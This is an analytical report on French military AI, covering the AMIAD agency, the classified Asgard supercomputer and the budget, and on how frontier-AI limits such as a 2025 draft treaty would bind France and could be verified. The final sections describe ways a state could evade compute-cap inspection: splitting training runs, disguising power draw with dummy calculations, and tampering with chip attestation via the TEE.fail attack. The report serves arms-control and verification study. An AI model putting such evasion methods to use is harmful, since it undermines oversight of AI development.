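# French defence AI and the prospects for limits on frontier AI

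## What a limit on frontier AI would ask of France

France is building AI for its armed forces and intends to keep control of it. The armed forces ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 and inaugurated a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, in September 2025. On 19 June 2026 the minister, Catherine Vautrin, announced that defence AI was now an essential security interest (Ministère des Armées, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). EU law lets a state invoke such an interest to set aside ordinary rules, including those on open procurement.

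Meanwhile, pressure has grown for an international limit on the technology. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote out such a ban as a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

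A binding cap on frontier AI would require France to forgo the most capable systems. This could conflict with its armed forces' desire for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run, change and keep using without another state's permission. The French government does not appear to have said publicly whether it would accept such a cap, so readers have to infer its position from what France has built, legislated and signed.

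### Strategic autonomy

The wish for sovereign AI comes from the older doctrine of strategic autonomy, which in French usage means the ability to judge a situation, decide and act without depending on an ally or supplier who might refuse. The National Strategic Review of July 2025, from the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN, 2025), lists "guaranteed autonomy of assessment and decision-making sovereignty" among the country's strategic objectives. The same list casts France as a driving force behind European strategic autonomy, and the doctrine doesn't require France to act alone. According to Defence24, a Polish defence news site, the review also calls for technological autonomy in key areas.

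The Ministère des Armées compares AI to nuclear technology. Its *Defence AI* (2024) says AMIAD exists so that France can master AI "so as not to depend on other powers", as General de Gaulle wanted when he launched the nuclear programme. *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, attributes the French emphasis on sovereignty to a contested and highly interdependent AI supply chain. It adds that France also has a commercial aim, which is to become an alternative supplier while the United States and China fight over critical technologies. The ministry's article includes an example of the dependence it fears, though it uses the example for another purpose. In July 2022, a Ukrainian commander said his side would have lost the war without Starlink, a satellite network owned by an American company.

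France's aim of technological sovereignty will probably outlast the current president. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release of 2 December, presented a public-private European venture for "sovereign AI research". Two days later, Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) described candidates for the 2027 presidential election clashing over how to achieve technological sovereignty and over Europe's part in it, which suggests that they share the aim but disagree about the means.

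### What a limit would count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the field advances. A model consists mostly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, which means running enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers a little at each step. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, at a small fraction of the original cost. It is the obvious way for a defence ministry to adapt a commercial model to its own documents and jargon.

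Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand of them would take 12 days.

Most proposals set limits in terms of compute because developers can estimate it before they start. But Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued, a fixed cap would after two years permit a model that would have taken nine times as much compute when the cap was set. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which could affect a defence agency with its own researchers. It does not restrict work on specific applications.

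A ministry that runs a two-year-old model on its own machines has sovereign AI, even though the model is far behind the frontier. If it rented the best American model over the internet, it would have frontier AI but not sovereign AI. A limit on frontier AI therefore conflicts with French policy only if the armed forces need models beyond the limit, or if enforcing it gives foreigners some control over the models France already has.

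### Four kinds of restraint

A restraint commitment is a state's promise not to build, or not to let others on its territory build, AI beyond an agreed limit.

The simplest version is a cap on training compute. Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. A cap applies to whoever does the training, so an army that trains its own large models falls under it unless the text exempts armies. An army that only runs finished models doesn't break the cap, but the cap would affect it later, when its supplier had no stronger model to sell.

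A halt at a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as help design a biological weapon. In principle this is a better target than compute, which is only a proxy for ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer it, but they object that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Armed forces may also want some of the abilities that a tester would flag as dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. A capability halt could therefore stop a military model that used far less compute than a cap would allow.

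Licensing with inspection lets large training runs go ahead once an outside body has approved them. *New AI safety treaty paper out* outlines a treaty of this type. Above a compute threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, information security and governance, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Ideally, the treaty would cover models "for civilian or military use". A defence ministry could keep its ambitions under such a treaty if it got a licence, but it would have to open its work, some of it secret, to auditors.

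Duties to test and report are the least demanding kind of limit. The developer notifies an authority of a training run, tests the model, hands over the results and carries on. Armed forces would keep all their capabilities but lose some secrecy, because the authority would learn that a model exists, how large it is and roughly when it will be ready.

### The 2025 draft agreement

The MIRI draft contains all four, which makes it a useful test case, but it is among the strictest proposals. MIRI thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and it set the draft's limits accordingly. It concedes that the political will for the draft does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a route to adoption that begins with much milder steps, such as a joint US-Chinese promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, with other countries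 joining later. France might face one of those milder versions long before the full text.

The full text sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ban | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
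| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

All further training of models that predate the agreement counts as "post-training", so it falls under the ban with the lower threshold. The limits are low compared with the computing power already used to train existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the general limit, and MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025.

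The limit would affect military fine-tuning less than the table suggests. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 100 billion weights, 10²² FLOP is therefore enough to train on about 17 billion tokens, far more text than a ministry would normally need to teach a model its vocabulary and procedures. Reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives scores, can use much more compute, and an ambitious programme could exceed 10²² FLOP.

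A defence ministry would find the requirements above the threshold very hard to accept. France would have to report all the training code and data, and the expected FLOP, to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement, and give its staff supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present and consent in writing, and either could refuse. The agency could also request copies of the model during training, and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. As protections, access is logged and inspectors may not carry data or storage devices out of the building.

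Separate rules cover hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, must be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. Each state has 120 days to draw up a register of these clusters, with their locations, chip types and quantities, and must update it at least every 90 days. The definition lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, with no exception for classified ones.

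None of the fifteen articles exempts armed forces. Article IV forbids each state to exceed the training limits or to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" do so. The agency can authorise larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Defence is not on that list, and the United States or China could veto adding it.

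Article VII, on checking how chips are used, comes closest to a concession. Sites that matter to national security may get more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security around visits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They still insist on verifying that nobody uses those sites for dangerous AI work, and worry that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken the agreement. If the agency decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a site, the operator must switch the chips off. The permitted methods include remote controls that would let the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, disable chips itself.

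Under the draft, French military AI would only partly meet the definition of sovereign AI. The armed forces could continue to run the models they already hold and change them freely using up to 10²² FLOP, but larger changes would need the consent of two foreign governments. Their continued use of the models would ultimately depend on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues leave the Council's later membership to negotiation. They expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including France, to join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests.

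The freeze would also favour countries that had trained stronger models before the agreement, because they could keep using them and nobody could legally train a rival from scratch. How much this would disadvantage France depends on how good its own models were when the freeze began. I would put this problem close to the top of any French list of objections, perhaps above the FLOP limits themselves.

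### Refusal, exemption or acceptance

France could answer a proposal of this kind in three ways.

Refusal means that France accepts no limits on its civilian or military AI. Under the MIRI draft, member states would by default deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. They would also treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which the draft allows them to counter with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. If France joined and later left, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters. A milder treaty would presumably put less pressure on a country that stayed out.

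If France accepted the limit with a defence exemption, French companies and laboratories would observe it, but the armed forces would not have to. The agreement could create the exemption through an explicit clause or by defining the covered models to exclude military ones. But other governments would expect the same treatment. If the American and Chinese armed forces could also train models without limit, the agreement would restrain companies but would not stop states from racing to build frontier AI.

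Full acceptance means that the limit applies to the armed forces as well as everyone else. Abecassis argues for it in terms familiar to defence ministries, presenting the MIRI agreement as a "defensive military coalition" of the sort that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. France could fully accept the limit without opening every classified machine room to foreign inspectors. Under managed access, inspectors check the facts relevant to the treaty while the host hides unrelated secrets. France could negotiate to keep Chinese officials away from a military supercomputer and still accept the limit, as long as it let some other method confirm that no banned training took place there. Demanding that nobody check the machine at all would in practice be asking for an exemption, even if the treaty didn't call it one.

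## AMIAD, the armed forces' AI agency

Whether France supported or opposed a limit on frontier AI, the armed forces ministry would probably ask AMIAD about the drawbacks of one. The agency is the ministry's reference expert on AI, and it also builds, buys and deploys AI for the forces. It would have a direct interest in opposing a limit if it trained frontier models, but less reason to object if it mostly adapts models that others have trained.

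Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced AMIAD on 8 March 2024 at the École polytechnique, a military engineering school near Paris. In *Ordre du jour de Monsieur Sébastien Lecornu, ministre des Armées* (Lecornu, 2024), he likened it to the atomic energy commission (CEA), which was created in 1945 and later designed the French bomb. He promised 300 engineers and doctoral researchers, and thought France could become one of three indispensable nations in AI. He said the agency would meet some military needs by itself but would "co-produce" with industry, a more modest role than the comparison with the CEA suggests.

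### A service under the minister

A decree of 23 April 2024 created AMIAD with effect from 1 May. Legally it is a "service with national competence", a type of government unit that works nationwide but, unlike the CEA, has no legal personality of its own. AMIAD is part of the ministry, so it can't formally take a position that the minister rejects.

The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle* (2024), dated 4 September, sets out the agency's internal rules. The director answers to the minister through an executive committee. The minister chairs this committee, which sets the ministry's AI strategy. The committee's permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the head of the arms procurement directorate (DGA), the secretary-general for administration and the director-general for digital affairs. Within the committee's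 strategy, the director signs defence contracts and acts as the technical authority on AI for the whole ministry, and his staff can certify AI products.

AMIAD's main site is at Bruz, near Rennes, on land belonging to a DGA technical centre. Its research hub occupies part of the École polytechnique campus at Palaiseau, and the agency also has a small office at the ministry's Paris headquarters. Lecornu opened the Palaiseau hub on 4 March 2025 and announced €15 million of investment, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). His successor, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new building at Bruz in June 2026. On the same day she gave AMIAD the job of implementing the "essential security interest" designation, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle : L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*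 (2026).

Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer who came from Google DeepMind, has run the agency from the start. *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bertrand Rondepierre* (Assemblée nationale, 2025) is the transcript of his hearing before the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025. AMIAD then had 105 people at Bruz and expected to have 115 within months. About three-quarters of new recruits were going into technical jobs, and he wanted serving military personnel to make up a tenth of the total. He couldn't match private salaries, but said pay had not stopped him from hiring. He expected many of his experts to leave eventually for large technology companies.

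In March 2026, a ministry profile still gave AMIAD's target as 300 people by the end of the year (reposted by the veterans' association AASSDN as *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, 2026). The ministry does not appear to have published a head-count since Rondepierre's testimony, so it is unclear whether AMIAD will reach the target.

The agency's place in the ministry may also change. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD would eventually join a new commissariat for the ministry's digital services, and that the ministry could start considering the move from the end of 2026. He expected to keep reporting to the minister.

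### The budget and the price of a frontier model

AMIAD's budget is usually given as €300 million a year, which probably overstates what the agency controls. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI*, a trade-press article, gives €300 million with no time period. If that sum were annual, it would roughly equal the whole ministry's allocation for AI. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale put planned spending on AI and data at nearly €2 billion for 2024–2030, or about €285 million a year.

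That total includes €0.6 billion that the ministry added in 2024. The extra money pays for:

- computers for restricted and secret data
- a supercomputer for training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks
- AMIAD's running costs and infrastructure
- individual AI projects

Rondepierre put the total at €1.8 billion and said the ministry had chosen not to transfer all of it to AMIAD. Many programmes stayed with the DGA. AMIAD's own budget is therefore probably well below €300 million a year.

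The €2 billion was still the reference figure in April 2026. In *Amendement n° 731 (Rect)*, the deputy François Cormier-Bouligeon (2026) proposed reserving €500 million within the €2 billion, with support from new money, for AI that assists commanders. The Assembly rejected the amendment. That summer Parliament updated the military spending plan with the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026 actualisant la programmation militaire* (Assemblée nationale et Sénat, 2026).

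The bill behind that law added €36 billion to the €400 billion already planned for defence. The Sénat's *Actualisation de la LPM 2024-2030* (2026), a summary from May, lists AI as one of many priorities for the new money, along with munitions, quantum technology, howitzers and lorries. The allocation for AI has probably grown as a result, though it isn't clear by how much. All these sums are plans, and there does not appear to be a public figure for what the ministry has spent on AI since 2024.

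The chips for a frontier training run would cost roughly what the ministry plans to spend on AI in a year. On the assumptions of the 2025 MIRI draft, 10,000 H100 chips would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the 10²⁵ FLOP that about 30 models had passed by 2025. At the draft's price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost a little over $310 million.

This estimate is rough. The ministry could use the chips for several more years, so the cost of the run might be nearer a tenth of that, and newer chips do more work for the money. But the estimate leaves out electricity, buildings, data, salaries and the experiments before the final run. France could probably pay for one such run if it gave up other AI projects. Keeping up with the leading developers would mean repeatedly paying for larger runs, and the present budget is far too small for that. Bernard Chaix, a deputy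 at the hearing, said the American technology giants were spending $200 billion a year, about a hundred times what France had planned for seven years.

Rondepierre said that France does not work on the same order of magnitude as the United States or China and has to accept that as a starting point. He said he would need the ministry's entire computer to retrain a large language model for defence in a more or less reasonable time. He nevertheless considered his resources sufficient for his job, which suggests that the job does not include competing at the frontier.

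### What AMIAD makes and what it buys

Rondepierre said AMIAD either makes a product itself, has a partner make it, or makes it jointly with a partner. He prefers to buy when a company can deliver the right quality on time and at the right price, since he then sees no reason to use his own teams. Joint work is often necessary because the ministry cannot freely share its confidential data.

By January 2025 the agency had delivered a chatbot for the ministry. It was also working with the army's technical section, which had shown an anti-drone gun with AI-assisted aiming during an exercise in southern France. AMIAD was building tools for the cyber command to detect fake images, video and sound in foreign influence campaigns, and to help prepare a response. Rondepierre said other cyber work was secret.

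These are mostly specialised products, and some need far less computing power than a general-purpose frontier model. For general-purpose models AMIAD turned to Mistral, and the agency now manages the ministry's framework agreement with the company, as Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports. Rondepierre saw the relationship as an exchange. The ministry gets Mistral's expertise, while Mistral gains experience with unusual material such as satellite imagery and can tell other customers that the armed forces trust its products. He didn't want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business.

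The agency accepts some dependence on foreign suppliers. Rondepierre said that Nvidia has a near-monopoly on the graphics processors used for AI and that the ministry has to buy them through its partners. He left the search for an alternative to the Élysée and the finance ministry. AMIAD also relied on technology controlled by foreign private companies. It checks outside products for security and for alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its users intend.

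He was less willing to depend on others for skills. He wanted AMIAD to be able to work alone if, for example, developers stopped releasing their models openly. AI for nuclear deterrence was his "ultimate example" of work that the state must keep under its own control. If an international limit on frontier AI discouraged open releases, the ministry would keep any weights it had already downloaded, so the loss would be gradual, but AMIAD would have a stronger reason to train models itself.

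### Dividing the work with the DGA

The DGA buys France's weapons and manages the programmes that develop them. Under the 2024 instruction, the DGA also makes some of AMIAD's purchases and helps it recruit, and AMIAD advises on AI in weapons programmes.

This division of responsibilities gives AMIAD much less control over AI in weapons than its name implies. At the hearing, the deputy Frank Giletti asked how much of the €700 million in 2025 commitments for an autonomous combat drone would go to AI. Rondepierre replied that the drone was one of the programmes that had stayed with the DGA, and that he sometimes met resistance from the people running them.

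Another obstacle is technical. Rondepierre explained that to put an AI model into a submarine or an aircraft, the state has to bring together a young AI company and the large contractor that built the vessel or plane. The contractor knows how the whole system works and often controls access to it. If the software has no standard interface for outside programs, an AI company can't add or replace a model without the contractor's help.

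In late 2026 the DGA, under its head, Patrick Pailloux, launched a broad revision of its contract clauses to try to remove this obstacle, according to *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026), an article in the Paris business and political newsletter La Lettre. The DGA wants contractors to supply open architectures, meaning systems that other suppliers' products can connect to, so that it can add AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

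If the revision succeeds, the forces will be able to replace the model in a weapon system when a better one appears, without waiting for a new version of the whole system. This would make them less dependent on any one contractor. They would also lose more from a cap on frontier AI, because they would be better placed to use any stronger models it prevented.

### An integrator with some training capacity

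AMIAD mainly integrates AI into military systems and working routines. Its July 2024 slides, AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), summarise its mission as "Mettre l'IA en production" (putting AI into production). The ministry had about 400 possible uses of AI when Rondepierre arrived, and it created the agency because too few were reaching the forces.

Alain Droniou, the agency's technical deputy director, discussed its more recent work in an October interview with Gabriel Thierry (2026), *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. Mistral supplies a general-purpose model, and the ministry applies it to military work such as drafting arms contracts and planning naval missions.

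There is some evidence to the contrary. AMIAD has a foundation-models team, for which it sought engineers interested in designing and training such models (*Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation F/H*). The ministry also bought Asgard partly for that purpose. But a foundation model can be much smaller than a frontier model, and many teams start from weights that someone else has trained.

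The agency's training capacity looks more like a safeguard against losing access to outside models than an attempt to overtake their developers. A cap set at or above the current frontier would hardly affect AMIAD's own training, but the much lower thresholds in the MIRI draft could.

### Who would decide

AMIAD would have a say in a French decision on such a limit but could not veto it. Rondepierre told the deputies that he advises on regulation and that other bodies conduct the negotiations. Other ministries can consult AMIAD through the usual interministerial channels. Under the 2024 instruction, AMIAD's partnerships staff contribute to work with international organisations, but the ministry's international relations officials coordinate that work.

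The agency does take part in some diplomacy. Rondepierre and General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, won British, German and Italian support for a NATO centre on defence AI in Rennes, due to open in 2027. The United States initially resisted the plan, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). This gives AMIAD contacts and credibility among allies, although persuading them to back a military centre is much easier than negotiating limits on the same technology.

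AMIAD's advice might not favour a cap. Rondepierre told the committee that he personally wasn't sure AI needed more regulation. He argued that AI spreads easily because anyone can run powerful algorithms on an ordinary computer, whereas nuclear technology requires complex facilities. He expected any new rules to cover how people use AI, as the EU's AI Act does for civilian systems. His argument is strong for finished models, which people can copy, but weaker for frontier training, which needs thousands of specialised chips and is the stage a compute cap would regulate. The deputies had asked about international rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in general, so his answer isn't a position on a training cap.

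The decision would belong to the president. Under the Constitution of 1958, the president negotiates and ratifies treaties, commands the armed forces and chairs the defence councils. The prime minister is responsible for national defence, and the foreign ministry would probably handle most of the negotiation. The president would probably settle France's position in the Defence and National Security Council, which includes the prime minister and the armed forces, foreign and finance ministers. AMIAD has no seat there. Its assessment would reach the president mainly through the armed forces minister, who would also hear from the chief of the defence staff and the head of the DGA. Either could probably do more than Rondepierre to stop a commitment.

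The president would not need Parliament's approval for a non-binding declaration. A treaty needs an act of Parliament before ratification if it changes French legislation, commits public money or concerns international organisation. A binding cap with its own inspection agency would probably do all three.

The Constitutional Council could also be a serious obstacle. In January 1999 it ruled that France could not ratify the statute of the International Criminal Court without amending the Constitution, partly because the court's prosecutor could carry out some investigations on French soil without French officials present. France amended the Constitution later that year. A treaty that let foreign inspectors veto French training runs, or let an international council switch off French chips, might well require another amendment. That would take a referendum or a three-fifths majority of deputies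 and senators voting together.

The composition of Parliament would then matter more than AMIAD's opinion. At the 2025 hearing, deputies from several parties pressed Rondepierre to protect French independence, and the centrist Geneviève Darrieussecq thought international rules were somewhat illusory because states respect so few of the existing ones. France elects a new president in spring 2027, who would be responsible for any treaty negotiated after that.

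## The Asgard supercomputer and the problem of inspecting it

If AMIAD trained a large model of its own, it would probably use Asgard, the armed forces ministry's classified supercomputer. A cap on training compute would therefore affect Asgard more directly than anything else the forces own. To enforce the cap, foreign inspectors would have to find out what the machine was doing without learning the military secrets on it.

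### The machine at Mont-Valérien

The ministry planned the computer and the agency together. In March 2024, Lecornu promised AMIAD's researchers the most powerful AI supercomputer in Europe with a "secret défense" classification (*Ordre du jour*, 2024). That October, the ministry gave the contract to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, and the French telecoms company Orange. The ministry's announcement set delivery for autumn 2025 and full operation for the end of that year (Ministère des Armées, 2024).

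Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris. The ministry inaugurated it on 4 September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The name abbreviates a French phrase meaning "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defence".

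The machine has no internet connection, and only French citizens with a security clearance may maintain it. According to a text reposted by AASSDN, the ministry wants to use it for its most sensitive data. Lecornu argued that it was "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material over a network that wasn't completely secure (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*).

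Lecornu said the ministry would offer computing time on Asgard to the higher education ministry and other departments, and would let French defence companies run their AI on it. He compared this to the way the atomic energy commission shared its machines in the 1960s. An exemption for Asgard could therefore cover work by companies and civilian departments as well as the armed forces.

The ministry does not appear to have published the type or number of chips in Asgard. Lecornu refused to give the machine's capacity in 2024, and Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* mentions only a dense cluster of modern AI chips joined by a fast network. Asgard's description as Europe's most powerful classified AI computer is little help in estimating its capacity, because other governments also say little about their classified machines.

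Two civilian systems give a sense of scale. The French public research computer Jean Zay received an extension of 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips in 364 servers, according to HPCwire. Mistral plans a computing platform with 18,000 newer chips in its first phase, according to NVIDIA.

No expansion of Asgard seems to be public either, but the ministry is considering successors. Along with the 2024 contract, it announced an industrial plan for defence AI supercomputers, led by the DGA. The plan could include research on future computer designs and a jointly funded research chair. The military branch of the atomic energy commission and the foreign intelligence service are also involved, which suggests that demand for such machines extends well beyond AMIAD. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025) records Rondepierre telling deputies that the computer then on order would be obsolete within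 a few years and that the ministry was drawing up a roadmap for its future computing.

### How sovereign is an American machine?

Asgard meets most of the definition of sovereign AI as long as the hardware lasts. French staff can run models on it and change them without asking anyone. HPE can't cut off service over the internet, and an American court order to HPE couldn't obtain data the company doesn't hold. The chips could still contain a hidden flaw or deliberate back door, but it would be hard to exploit because Asgard has no connection to the outside world.

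France depends on the United States mainly for its next supercomputer. Asgard very probably uses Nvidia chips, given the company's near-monopoly, although Rondepierre didn't say so outright. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the US government can require a licence to export them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip sales to most countries but exempted France and 17 other allies. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. France kept its access both times, but the US government made the decisions.

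Choosing a French manufacturer would solve only part of the problem. France has one in Bull, which the state has renationalised. In September 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) reported the company's first major deal under public ownership. Bull has spent €80 million modernising its factory in Angers. But the AI servers it builds there use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l'IA de demain* (Leroy, 2026). Alice Recoque, a European supercomputer that Bull is building in France, will use AI accelerators from AMD, another American company. Its design also includes a processor from the European firm SiPearl, as the CEA notes, but the AMD chips will do most of the AI work.

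A French-built Asgard would still have had advantages, since fewer foreigners would know how it was put together and French engineers could repair more of it, but it would not have freed France from American export policy. Army Recognition presents the ministry's contract with Mistral as a way to avoid structural dependence on American technology providers, yet the French models will most likely also run on American chips. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* treats such dependence as a central issue for the forces' freedom of action.

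France's dependence on American chips would weaken its position if it refused a limit that the United States supported. France could ignore the limit while Asgard remained useful, perhaps for five years, but would then need new chips. The dependence would matter much less if the United States opposed the limit or stayed out of it.

### Would a compute cap bind Asgard?

To find out how much training a machine can do, multiply four numbers:

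training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips lose time waiting for data and for each other, so the figure is well below 100%. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

Suppose Asgard had 1,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is close to the H100's peak in the number format commonly used for training. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation the total is:

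1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about as much as training DeepSeek-V3 took, which puts it over the MIRI draft's general limit. The table shows how long such a machine and the two civilian systems would each need to reach various limits, assuming that Mistral's newer chips are two and a half times as fast as an H100.

| Amount of training | 1,000 H100-class chips | Jean Zay extension (1,456 H100s) | Mistral's first phase (18,000 newer chips) |
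|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP: reporting and approval begin in the MIRI draft | 7 hours | 5 hours | 9 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP: the draft's ban on further training of finished models | 3 days | 2 days | 1.5 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP: the draft's general ban | 29 days | 20 days | 15 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP: the EU's threshold for extra duties on developers | 9.5 months | 6.5 months | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP: a round figure for a large frontier run | 8 years | 5.4 years | 9 weeks |

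Scher and colleagues' figure of 12 days for 10²⁴ FLOP on a thousand chips assumes the chips run at peak speed throughout. But a real run could be faster than the table shows, because recent chips can train about twice as fast in less precise number formats. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute and some frontier models have probably used less.

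The missing chip count matters little. A machine needs only about 320 H100-class chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and about 32 to reach 10²³. Asgard almost certainly has more than 320. The draft's limits would therefore forbid training that Asgard can do. They would also cover some of the work the ministry bought it for, which was training and specialising AI models.

Asgard would need about 32,000 H100-class chips to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is more than 20 times as many as in the Jean Zay extension, and I know of no evidence that Asgard is anywhere near that large. Reaching the lower EU threshold in the same time would take about 3,200 chips. Leaving aside whether EU law applies to a military machine, Asgard could conceivably reach that threshold if the ministry bought newer chips or reserved the whole machine for most of a year.

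Few organisations would give up their only large classified computer for that long. Rondepierre said that retraining a language model would occupy the ministry's whole computer. He may have meant an older machine, because Asgard had not yet arrived, but a long run on Asgard would also hold up other teams.

### What an inspector would need to know

An inspector checking a compute cap has to establish four facts:

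- where France keeps its large groups of AI chips, including any it has not declared
- how many chips each site has, and of what type
- whether the chips are training models or only running finished ones
- how much compute each training run uses in total, even if the operator pauses it or moves it between sites

The last two are the hardest. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from use, because the model spends much of the process producing answers, as it would in ordinary use, and only part of it adjusting its weights. An operator could also split a large run into several smaller ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced, so the inspector needs a record linking a model to the earlier versions it was trained from.

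The inspector doesn't need to know what a model is for to establish any of these facts. But examining the evidence for them could expose things France would want to hide. Army Recognition lists radar signals, electronic-warfare recordings, video and underwater sound among the data that machines like Asgard handle. A collection of submarine sounds would reveal which vessels the French navy can recognise and, by omission, which it can't. The weights of a model trained on that collection would be nearly as valuable to an enemy, who could test disguises against a stolen copy until one worked.

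The timing of the work is sensitive too. If the forces suddenly retrained their image-recognition models on pictures of desert terrain, a foreign observer might guess where they were about to go. During a crisis, even a rise in activity could be a clue, without the observer knowing what the computer was working on. France would also want to conceal the layout of the network, the security controls and the names of the staff, all of which would help someone planning an attack.

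### Counting chips, metering power and checking the work

Inspectors can already count chips by comparing serial numbers in the racks with the supplier's records, and they don't have to open every server. If France had swapped or misreported 5% of the chips, checking 60 at random would reveal at least one of them about 95% of the time.

An inspector can also use a chip count to work out the most computing the machine could do. Even at peak speed all year, 1,000 H100-class chips could perform only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An annual count would therefore be enough to show, without access to any data or models, that Asgard at that size had not broken a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own. Under a cap of 10²⁴, the machine could exceed the limit in 12 days at peak speed, so the count would prove almost nothing and the inspector would need to know more about the work itself.

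France's dependence on American hardware would make its chips easier to count. HPE must know what it delivered, and the American government could probably find out. The number of chips in Asgard is therefore more of a secret from China and Russia than from the United States. Sales records could also help reveal chips at undeclared French sites, although they would not show any that France bought through intermediaries.

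Inspectors could make a rougher check by monitoring power use, without entering the machine room. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, so a thousand of them would use about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. A meter on the supply cable could therefore reveal a large undeclared expansion. Detailed power readings can also help inspectors infer the type of work, since large training runs tend to draw power in regular cycles as thousands of chips compute and exchange results together, while ordinary use rises and falls with demand.

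The meters exist, but they are much less reliable for telling training from other work, particularly if the operator runs dummy calculations to disguise the pattern. Detailed readings would also expose surges in military activity. France could release only monthly averages, which would protect the timing of operations but remove most of the evidence of training.

Workload attestation is meant to answer the question directly. The chip or an attached device produces a signed statement of what the chip has been running, and the inspector checks the signature. Part of this technology is already on sale in Nvidia's H100, which has a built-in cryptographic key that can be used to prove that the chip is genuine and is running approved firmware in a protected mode. The H100 can't yet be used to prove that it took no part in a training run above a given size.

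Existing attestation is also vulnerable to physical tampering, which an inspector at Mont-Valérien would need protection against. Its designers mainly wanted to protect customers who rent computers from someone else, but a state under inspection would own the building and have unlimited time alone with the hardware. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. The researchers could then forge statements about the protected state of Nvidia chips.

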